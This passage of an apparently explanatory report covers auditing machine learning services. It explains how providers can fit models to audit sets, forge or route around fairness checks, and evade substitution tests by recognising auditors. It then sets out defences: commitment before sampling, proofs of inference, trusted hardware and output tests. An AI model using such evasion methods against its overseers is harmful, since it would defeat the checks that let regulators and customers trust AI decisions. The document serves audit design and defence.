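No insurer would want a model that gets 70% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, since guessing does better. Another experiment, which used ACSEmployment as a stand-in for insurance claims, is closer to what an insurer might want. The model denied about as many claims in the audit as an honest model would, but it denied nearly all claims in the fresh data. It was still right on about 60% of the fresh cases, because about that share called for a denial.

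An accuracy of 99% might also make an auditor suspicious, because honest models for comparable tasks were wrong about 10% to 20% of the time in the 2025 simulations by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues. But a provider could avoid that suspicion by aiming for a lower score.

The evidence for other kinds of model is more limited. The manipulation also worked on XGBoost models for three datasets. A neural network trained on ACSEmployment averaged 88.8% accuracy in the audit and 69.8% on fresh data. Luck and colleagues proved that their method works for decision trees, but they have no such proof for neural networks.

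They also report that the manipulation works when the provider knows only a small part of the audit set. Their experiments don't isolate this effect, because a single setting controlled both how much of the audit set the provider used and how badly the model behaved elsewhere. Simple arithmetic suggests that whether a small part is enough depends on the audit. If a model is right on every case the provider knows and on 30% of the others, the provider must know roughly 93% of the audit set for the model to score 95%. If the model is right on 90% of the others, knowing half is enough.

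A provider needs much less knowledge to disguise a modest fairness gap. The lender from the earlier examples has to change ten of 400 decisions to pass. It can change the decision for any man it now approves or any woman it now refuses. These applicants make up 57.5% of the audit set, so a random 18 of the 400 applications would typically include ten of them.

### Comparing the training data with the audit set

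Because the manipulation is in the training data, an auditor might ask the provider to prove that those data resemble the audit set. Luck and colleagues tested this defence with Welch's t-test, which compares averages, and Levene's test, which compares how widely values vary. Neither test detected the fitted data when applied to one characteristic at a time, such as age or education.

The fitted data matched the audit set more closely than honest data did. In one comparison of ages, the t-test gave a difference of 0.65 for honest data and 0.003 for fitted data, where zero is a perfect match. An auditor could treat this as a warning sign. The researchers reply that a provider could loosen the match, but would then be more likely to fail the audit.

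They also proved that a provider can always pass Welch's t-test, and that the same approach defeats any test that depends only on the overall shape of the data and is little affected by any single record. They think other tests are unlikely to work, but have not ruled them out.

### Nine earlier schemes

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes for certifying hidden models and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six offer proofs of accuracy: a 2020 scheme for decision trees by Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues, zkCNN (2021) for image networks, and ezDPS (2023) for several older machine learning methods. Their designers don't specify when the provider learns the audit set but suggest using public datasets, which any provider could study beforehand.

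In the other three vulnerable schemes, the provider supplies the data. Confidential-PROFITT relies on the provider to commit honestly to its real training data. Confidential-DPproof (2024), which certifies that people's privacy was protected during training, lets the provider choose the data. In P2NIA (2025), by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the provider sends the auditor artificial records and its model's answers, but doesn't prove that the model gave them.

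FairProof avoids the problem because it certifies each applicant's own decision and uses no audit set, but it therefore offers no assurance before the model is in use. OATH can fall back on checks of customers' real queries, but a provider that supplies the dataset for OATH's initial certificate can fit its model to that dataset. Franzese and colleagues had criticised the same weakness in Confidential-PROFITT.

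The remaining scheme, published by Daniel Kang and colleagues in 2022, gets the order right. The provider commits to its model, the customer commits to a test set, and both pay a deposit. The customer reveals the test set only after these steps. The provider loses its deposit if it can't prove the accuracy it promised. Even this scheme has no formal guarantee for cases outside the test set.

Luck and colleagues stress that the earlier cryptography is still technically correct. The proofs establish what their designers claimed, but an auditor could easily take them to establish more. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue more broadly, in *Don't Trust the Process*, that methods for verifying claims about AI share unexamined assumptions, which dishonest providers can exploit and which lead people to trust the results too much.

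*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) proposes certificates that a model will perform well beyond its training data, but explicitly excludes providers that choose or forge the dataset they commit to. A regulator who suspects a provider of cheating could not rely on such a certificate.

### Commit, sample, prove

As a remedy, the provider first commits to its model. The auditor then draws n cases at random from the population and sends them to the provider, which proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the standard on these cases. Any sound proof system will do, including those for neural networks. In Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, the provider already publishes its commitment before the auditor sends a question, so the auditor could include newly drawn cases in the question.

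A random sample never matches the population exactly, so the guarantee needs some slack. Luck and colleagues add a relaxed property, F̃, which is slightly weaker than F. For an accuracy audit, let t be the highest error rate the auditor wants to allow and δ a margin for sampling error. The three properties are then:

F: the true error rate is at most t

f: the error rate on the audit set is at most t + δ

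F̃: the true error rate is at most t + 2δ

The auditor accepts the model if the provider proves f. This can go wrong in two ways. A model with property F has a true error rate of at most t, so it fails only if its measured error rate is more than δ too high. A model without property F̃ has a true error rate above t + 2δ, so it passes only if its measured error rate is more than δ too low. Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured rate misses the true one by δ or more with probability at most

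2·exp(−2nδ²)

This is therefore an upper limit on the chance of either mistake. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 0.02, nδ² is 4, so the limit is 2·exp(−8), or about 0.0007. Halving the margin to 0.01 requires 40,000 cases to keep the same limit. The limit in the full guarantee also includes the probability that the provider forges the proof or breaks the commitment, which should be negligible.

If the insurer's auditor allows an error rate of 5% and uses a margin of 2 percentage points, a pass is strong evidence that the model's true error rate is at most 9%. A model with a true error rate of 7% would pass about half the time. An auditor who needs assurance that the true rate is at most 5% therefore has to set a stricter limit or draw a larger sample.

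The calculation also covers only one attempt. A provider that submitted 100 bad models, each tested on fresh data, would have up to a 6.5% chance of getting at least one through. An auditor should limit the number of attempts or use a sample large enough to account for them.

For the demographic parity gap, Luck and colleagues set the margins at 2δ for the test and 4δ for the relaxed property. They show that the chance of a mistake is at most 4·exp(−2mδ²), where m is the number of people in the smaller group. With δ at 0.02, getting this bound below 0.001 takes 10,368 people in each group. The Hoeffding formula for the difference between two rates, which the regulator used earlier, gives the same assurance with 4,751 people in each group. With either formula, a lender that passes with a permitted gap of 0.10 might have a true gap of up to 0.18.

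### Why the order matters

If the provider commits to a model before the test cases are drawn, the cases are random with respect to that model, as Hoeffding's inequality requires. If the provider saw the cases first, the sample would have to be accurate for every model it might choose, as in Yan and Zhang's sampling bound. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, keeping the margin of 0.02 and the error limit of 0.001 would take nearly 28 billion cases. When the provider commits first, the sample has to be accurate for only one model, and 10,000 cases are enough.

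The provider may know in advance which population the auditor will sample, because the audit should encourage providers to train models that do well on that population. Only the particular test cases must remain unpredictable until the provider has fixed the model.

In their security proof, Luck and colleagues had to account for the fact that most practical commitments could in principle be opened to two different models, although finding two such models is computationally infeasible. They therefore imagine rewinding the provider to the moment after its commitment and giving it a new audit set. If the provider uses the same model again, that model is tested on cases drawn independently of it, so a bad model will probably fail. If the provider uses a different model, it has broken the commitment by opening it to two models.

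The order matters even when the model isn't secret. An auditor who receives the weights before drawing the cases gets the same protection without a zero-knowledge proof. In NIST's face recognition tests, developers similarly hand over their software before it processes the hidden images.

### Reusing an audit set

The provider needs the cases to construct its proof, so it has a copy of them by the end of the audit. It can fit its next model to that copy, so committing to that model before receiving the same cases again would not help. Dwork and colleagues studied a milder problem, in which the analyst learned only scores and the test data became less reliable gradually. Any change to the model therefore requires a new commitment and a new audit set. An insurer that updated its model every month would need 120,000 fresh claims a year.

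The auditor can still reuse the same cases to test the model that the provider committed to before seeing them. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows that the required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of criteria, as long as the auditor fixes the criteria before drawing the cases. By the formula above, keeping the total chance of a mistake below 0.001 takes about 9,500 cases for one criterion and 12,400 for ten.

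The auditor could also use one sample to test several providers. If 20 insurers committed to their models by the same date, the auditor could test all of them on the same 10,000 claims. Even if all 20 models were bad, the chance that any would pass would be at most about 1.3%. The auditor would have to keep the claims secret until the last insurer had committed.

Luck and colleagues suggest two alternatives to collecting new data for every audit. The auditor could use secure multi-party computation to keep the test cases hidden from the provider during the test, which would add to the cost. Or it could audit continuously using customers' real queries. Those queries are always new, but some customers will already have received bad decisions by the time the auditor finds a problem.

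### Certificates of private training

The remedy doesn't work for every property. Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's record, usually because the provider adds random noise during training. More noise gives better protection but a less useful model, so a provider has a reason to add too little. Confidential-DPproof lets the provider prove that it followed the noisy procedure correctly on the data it committed to.

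The standard calculation of how much noise to add assumes that each person contributes one record, so a person with several records has weaker protection than the certificate states. In the simplest version of differential privacy, a privacy parameter of 1 means that adding one record can make any outcome at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. If the same person has ten records, adding all of them can make an outcome up to e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely.

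An auditor can't tell from fresh cases drawn after the commitment whether a model protects privacy, because privacy depends on the relationship between the model and its training data. The auditor could try to work out from the model who was in those data. But such tests often take a lot of computation, and they rely on assumptions about the data that are hard to check while the data remain hidden.

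Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record with a separate cryptographic key. The provider would then prove that every record had a different signer. This would prevent the provider from repeating one person's record, but they leave open how to do it efficiently and whether it would stop other kinds of manipulation.

### Where the fresh data come from

The remedy also requires the auditor to draw random cases from the right population. If the provider chooses the cases, committing to a model first doesn't help much, because the provider can choose cases that suit that model. The selected samples that Lafargue and colleagues studied could look representative and still hide a violation. The insurer's auditor would need an independent source of claims and reliable judgements of which ones the insurer should have approved.

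Couteau and colleagues studied how much of this work an untrusted provider could take over. They write g for the distance between results the auditor must accept and results it must reject, which corresponds to 2δ in the accuracy audit. Unless the true rate is close to 0 or 1, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g² fresh cases, and no exchange of messages with the provider can reduce this number.

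The provider can save the auditor most of the work of assessing the cases, which is a large saving if each assessment takes an expert's time. The provider assesses the whole sample, and the auditor checks only a random subset. The number of checks needed is roughly proportional to 1/g, where g is the share of results the provider misreported. For example, 74 checks would have a 95% chance of catching a provider that misreported 4% of the results.

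However, experts may disagree about, for example, whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. If the provider's and the auditor's experts give opposite verdicts on 1% of cases, the usable distance shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 and the required sample roughly quadruples.

The auditor could also use artificial cases from a public generator. Both sides would first fix the model, the generator and the criteria. A public random number drawn later, such as a lottery result, would determine the cases, so neither side could influence the selection and other auditors could reproduce it. The auditor would still have to choose its spot checks secretly, after the provider had reported its results.

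A certificate based on artificial cases applies only to the population that the generator produces. If no event's probability differs by more than 0.02 between that population and the real one, the overall error rates in the two populations are within 0.02 of each other. But under Couteau and colleagues' formula, the approval rate for a group that makes up 10% of the artificial population could be off by as much as 2 × 0.02/(0.10 − 0.02), or 0.50. Their protocols don't measure how much the two populations differ, and measuring this might take a large sample of real cases.

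Real cases avoid this problem, but the guarantee still covers only the population the auditor sampled and the quantity it measured. If an insurer has a true error rate of 5%, all its errors could fall on a group that files a tenth of the claims, and half of that group's claims would then be decided wrongly. To rule this out, the auditor would have to test enough fresh claims from that group separately.

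## Checking that the model in use is the model that was audited

When an insurer passes an audit on fresh claims, the result applies to the model it committed to, and customers benefit only if the same model decides their claims. Providers have an everyday reason to use a different one, because a smaller or more compressed model costs less to run and its text often looks just as good. Someone else may also interfere even if the developer is honest. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that secretly substitute a cheaper model and attackers who tamper with the text.

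A provider can prove in zero knowledge that an answer came from the committed weights, or run the model on hardware that attests which program is running. Without the provider's cooperation, an outsider can only compare the returned text to what the claimed model would write.

### Proving a single answer

A proof of inference ties the decision a customer receives to a committed model, but the customer also needs to know that the auditor approved that commitment. Luck and colleagues note that the auditor can sign the commitment. Without a signature, the insurer could publish a commitment to an untested model and truthfully prove that its answers came from that model.

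Language models are hard to fit into this scheme because they are large and because they normally run in floating-point arithmetic. This arithmetic rounds after every step, so the result depends on the order of the additions. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that this order changes with the software and with how many requests the server handles together. If the rounding changes one token, everything the model writes after it changes too. The same weights and prompt can therefore give several results, so there is no unique answer to prove. Most proof systems avoid this problem by replacing the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers.

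An early system, zkLLM (2024), proved answers from models with up to 13 billion parameters. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, took 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor for the much smaller GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Two far faster systems, Anthropic's FlashProve and Solberg's Sable, appeared in November 2026. The table gives Solberg's figures for the three systems that run on a graphics processor (GPU). The time per token is the proving time divided by the number of tokens the model read or wrote.

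| System | Model | Tokens covered | GPU | Proving time | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | A100 | 803 seconds | 392 milliseconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 seconds | 9 milliseconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds | 23 milliseconds |

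GPUs account for part of the progress. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that on 32 CPU threads, without a GPU, the smallest GPT-2 took 104 seconds for 16 tokens and the large version took 526 seconds. Some published speeds are projections. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model layer by layer, but its measurements of complete layers stop at a width of 128, and its GPU time for GPT-2 is an estimate.

The systems in the table prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks that a single token is the committed model's most likely next token. The 223 seconds therefore cover 24 checked tokens, at about nine seconds each. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling or detect when the provider has cut a reply short. Sable checks every token of the reply and the rule for when to stop. It also checks sampling, using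 random numbers that depend on a value the client supplies, so the provider can't rerun the model until it gets an answer it prefers.

Unlike FlashProve, Sable doesn't hide the model's weights. About 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal the whole model, so Solberg offers Sable for models with public weights. FlashProve's protection also runs out, but much later, because one commitment lasts for at most 688,127 batches, or 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. The provider then needs a new commitment, and the auditor would have to confirm that it hides the same weights.

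A Sable proof is 135 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. FlashProve's proofs are about 19 megabytes per request. For zkLLM, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a proof size of 183 kilobytes on a model with seven billion parameters. According to Solberg, proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. Proving takes about 50 times as long as answering the request with Solberg's own software and about 90 times as long as answering it with ordinary 8-bit software. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve.

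The verifier has to trust only the mathematics and the software, not the provider or a hardware manufacturer. Both new systems build their commitments from hash functions, whereas zkLLM uses elliptic curves, so a weakness in discrete logarithms wouldn't break the new systems' commitments. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol correct in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The team has only tested the code that implements the protocol, so that code could still contain errors.

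### Auditing the version that can be proved

A provider that uses Sable has to serve customers the whole-number version of its model, which differs slightly from the original. On a standard collection of text, the two versions of Qwen2.5 chose the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Their scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU were closer, at 81.8% and 83.2%. An auditor who wants to measure a fairness gap in the model customers use should therefore test the whole-number version instead of the original.

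Serving that version is also slower. With 32 long requests at once, Solberg's software produced 213 tokens a second, compared with 366 for the ordinary 8-bit version. The slowdown affects every answer, including those for which nobody requests a proof.

### Proving a random sample of answers

An auditor can cut the cost by asking for proofs of only a few answers. The provider must first fix all its answers, for example by giving each customer a signed receipt, and learn only afterwards which ones it has to prove. If a share q of the answers came from another model, k randomly chosen proofs catch at least one of them with probability

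1 − (1 − q)^k

If a provider diverts 10% of its requests to a cheaper model, 30 proofs give the auditor a 96% chance of detecting it and cost less than $2 at Solberg's price. If it diverts 1%, the auditor needs 299 proofs for a 95% chance, at about $19. These numbers don't depend on how many customers the provider has. But the method is poor at protecting individuals. A provider that singled out 20 customers in a million would go undetected after 299 proofs more than 99% of the time.

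The formula assumes that the provider can never prove a substituted answer. A one-token check is weaker, because two models often choose the same token. A provider that swapped one version of Qwen2.5 for the other for every answer would pass such a check about 86% of the time, so the auditor would need 21 checks for a 95% chance of noticing.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies spot checks to the calculation behind a single reply. The provider runs its ordinary floating-point model, so it doesn't need a whole-number version, and records the values that pass between steps. After the provider commits to these records, the protocol selects steps at random. The provider then proves that the recorded result of each selected step matches an exact calculation to within the expected rounding error. The proof therefore covers only a fraction of the work.

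Song's protocol needs many more samples than the formula suggests. If half of the steps are wrong, seven random samples include a wrong one with a probability above 99%. But the protocol derives the selection from a hash of the provider's own records, so a provider that dislikes the selection can change an irrelevant detail and try again. Song allows for 2^64 attempts and wants the total chance that the provider escapes detection to stay below 2^-40. With 105 samples, each attempt succeeds with a probability of 2^-105, so the total chance is at most 2^-41. The protocol takes 105 samples from each of three separate pools of steps and tokens, or 315 in total. If an outside source supplies the randomness, Song accepts a weaker guarantee and allows for fewer attempts, which reduces the total to 153.

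Even then, the default settings guarantee detection only when a provider gets at least half of the work wrong, so a provider could skip just under half of the calculation in every reply. Song argues that common ways of saving money cross this threshold, since sending a request to a cheaper model makes every step wrong. Lowering the threshold to a tenth requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof.

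The saving has not yet been shown on large models. Generating a proof with 153 samples took 450 seconds on a GPU for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, although checking it took about 10 milliseconds. Song also has not finished the argument that the fastest version of the proof reveals nothing about the model.

### Faster checks on the model's internal values

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much faster approach. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, then reveals those along one path through the network. On a model with seven billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, against 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The method is faster because it replaces cryptographic assumptions with an assumption, supported by experiments, that different models produce distinguishable values. The provider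 also has to reveal the weights along the path, so each check discloses a small part of the model.

An auditor who holds the weights can use *TOPLOC*. The provider stores a fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, using 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens. The auditor runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the fingerprints. In the published tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms, even on different types of GPU. Song objects that customers of a closed service have neither the weights nor the hidden prompt. They therefore can't use the method, but a regulator with the power to demand both could.

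### Fairness certificates for real decisions

With proofs of inference, an auditor can also check the gap in the decisions that a lender's actual customers receive, as OATH allows.

Suppose our lender has committed to a model with a gap of 0.10, but its customers experience a gap of 0.15. If equal numbers of men and women apply, at least 2.5% of the decisions must differ from the committed model's. Every customer holds a receipt for their decision, and the auditor demands proofs for a random selection of these decisions. If the auditor demands 120 proofs, it has a 95% chance of finding a decision that the lender can't prove came from the committed model.

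The lender could instead invent customers. If it has decided 10,000 applications from each group and approved 60% of the men and 45% of the women, it can add 1,000 fictitious women with excellent finances. The committed model approves them all, which raises the women's rate to 50% and lowers the gap from 0.15 to 0.10. Every proof is valid because the model did make these decisions. The auditor therefore has to verify that the people on the receipts exist, which cryptography applied to the model can't do.

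### Attestation by trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment offers similar assurance without a long calculation. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret signing key and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the insurer starts its service in the protected part of the processor, the hardware computes a hash of the program it loads. That program then hashes the model's weights and stops if the hash doesn't match that of the audited weights.

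A customer's software then sends a random number, so that the insurer can't reuse an old report. The processor signs a new report containing the program's hash, the random number and an encryption key that the program has just created. The customer's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the one the auditor approved. It then encrypts the claim with the key from the report. Only the approved program can read the claim, so the insurer can't pass it to another model unless that program is written to do so. If the model runs on a GPU, the GPU also needs protection and its own report.

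The auditor can run its tests in the same way and sign a certificate that includes the hash of the weights, which ties the certificate to the service. A hash identifies a program exactly but does not show what the program does, so the uninspected code in the pilot by Trask and colleagues mattered.

Peng and colleagues rate trusted hardware as having low overhead, compared with moderate to high for zero-knowledge proofs, but only a limited ability to verify a calculation. The user has to trust the manufacturer and the platform. Song says this includes trusting the manufacturer's master keys, the processor's built-in software, and its resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. The approach also requires particular GPUs and, according to Song, doesn't extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium.

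The signing key matters most, because anyone who extracts it from a processor can sign a report for a program that never ran, and the customer's software would accept it. Hardware security usually protects a tenant from the data center's owner, but in an audit the provider may be both, and can then open the machine and attack it for as long as it likes. An auditor can reduce this risk by requiring the provider to rent attested machines from an independent operator.

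Companies already sell access to models on attested hardware. Phala's *Anthropic* (2026), a product page for the closed model Claude Opus 5, also advertises a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.8 27B on an attested H200 GPU. For Claude, the page lists a "gateway report" and an "attested upstream". A buyer would need to find out what each measured, because an attested gateway shows which program forwarded a request but doesn't by itself identify the weights that produced the response.

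### Testing the text that comes back

Users who get neither proofs nor attestations can still test whether a service's text fits the model it claims to run. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test to detect providers that send a fraction of their requests to a cheaper model. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, so the test is limited to models whose weights are public or otherwise available to the auditor.

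The auditor sends 200 different prompts and runs each reply through its own copy of the model. For each token, the copy gives a surprisal s, which is high if the model considered the token unlikely. It also gives the average surprisal H and the variance σ² to expect if the model had chosen the token itself. The score for the whole reply is

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

Replies from the claimed model should score around zero. Under a normal approximation, only about one in 740 would score above 3, so a batch of 200 replies from that model would usually contain none. A reply from another model often includes tokens that are improbable under the claimed model, which raises the score.

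Honest providers complicate this because they choose different settings. One makes the model's word choice more random, another penalises repetition, and a third adds a system prompt, a hidden instruction placed before the user's text. These choices tend to shift the scores of all the replies together, whereas partial substitution makes some replies stand out. The auditor therefore first adjusts the temperature, which controls randomness, until the scores centre on zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares that count with the counts from its own copy of the model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

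The researchers found 37 commercial endpoints offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. Ten of these used 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature, and another lacked complete data. On the remaining 26, which the researchers took to be honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. At that rate, a regulator testing 100 honest services would accuse about seven of them.

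In experiments that mixed in replies from cheaper models, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings when 10% of the replies came from a substitute. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

In one setting, the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. With longer replies and default settings, the test caught it 69% of the time when the substitute ran on one company's servers and never when it ran on the developer's own platform. Even with a quarter of the replies replaced, the detection rate on the developer's platform rose only to 7%. Both companies were nominally running the same substitute, so the difference must come from how they ran it. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that the provider hasn't switched to a close relative of the claimed model.

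Older tests did worse under these conditions. Model Equality Testing, a method from 2024, compares a sample of text from the service with a sample from the reference model. The researchers adapted it and set the threshold high enough to accept all the legitimate configurations. With 200 requests, this version never detected a 10% substitution. The method can still help when the auditor knows exactly which settings an honest provider would use.

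Reduced precision also makes the comparison harder. Solberg found that an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the 16-bit original at 95.5% of positions, while its MMLU score differed by only 0.2 points. If the disagreements fell at random, only about 1% of 100-token replies would be identical. A test that required identical text would fail nearly every provider that used 8-bit weights. *API-TAIL* counts 8-bit weights as legitimate, so a customer who paid for 16-bit precision but received 8-bit shouldn't expect to find out from its test.

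For closed models, the auditor can compare a reseller's service with the developer's official one. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's factual knowledge as a fingerprint. In tests across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved money and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Sixteen comparisons are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since even a method with a 17% false-alarm rate would raise none about 5% of the time. The method also can't detect changes a developer makes to its official service, because the reference changes too.

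*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a test that asks a service for random numbers or strings and uses the characteristic patterns in each model's outputs to detect a substitution. IRIS also estimates what fraction of requests went to another model and which model that was. The auditor fixes the number of queries before contacting the suspect service, and so can't keep querying until the result suggests a substitution.

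A provider could still defeat all these tests by recognising the auditor and answering with the audited model. A stream of requests for random numbers is easy to notice, but *API-TAIL* draws on real conversations, code and mathematics, which look much more like ordinary traffic. Spot checks with proofs don't need to look like ordinary traffic, because the provider learns which answers the auditor will check only after giving them.

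### When the weights are only part of the service

The responses a customer receives depend on more than the model's weights. Instructions in a chatbot's system prompt can lead it to favour some products, a filter can block a reply, and a router can send a request to any of several models. The provider can change any of these without changing the audited weights.

| Method | System prompt | Sampling and stopping | Filters and routing |
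|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Covered if the verifier knows the prompt | Covered | Not covered |
| FlashProve-Next | Covered and kept hidden | Covered, but sampling only up to the threshold | Each further model needs its own commitment |
| Trusted hardware | Covered if inside the attested program | Covered if inside the attested program | Covered if inside the attested program |
| *API-TAIL* | Tolerates ordinary changes | Tolerates ordinary changes | Detects only unusual text |

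Song's commitment includes the hidden prompts, the sampling rule and the stopping rule, so the provider can't secretly replace them. The commitment doesn't guarantee that information from outside tools is true. Trusted hardware can cover a whole service, but then every edit to a system prompt changes the hash and needs the auditor's approval. A provider will be tempted to load the prompt from outside the attested program so that it can edit the prompt freely, but then the attestation doesn't cover the prompt.

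The tolerance that keeps *API-TAIL* from falsely flagging honest providers also makes it poor at detecting changes to the system prompt. That is reasonable for a customer checking that they are getting the model they paid for, but it is a serious gap in a fairness audit, because a sentence in the system prompt could change who gets a loan.

Routing can create a bias that no test of the individual models would find. Suppose a lender has two models. The first approves 60% of both men and women, and the second approves 40% of both, so each passes an audit with no gap in approval rates. If the lender sends 90% of men but only 50% of women to the first model, it approves 58% of men and 50% of women, a gap of 8 percentage points. Every customer could still receive a valid proof that an audited model made their decision. The auditor has to measure decisions as they leave the service to find the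 gap. The lender's commitment has to include the router to prevent the gap from growing later.
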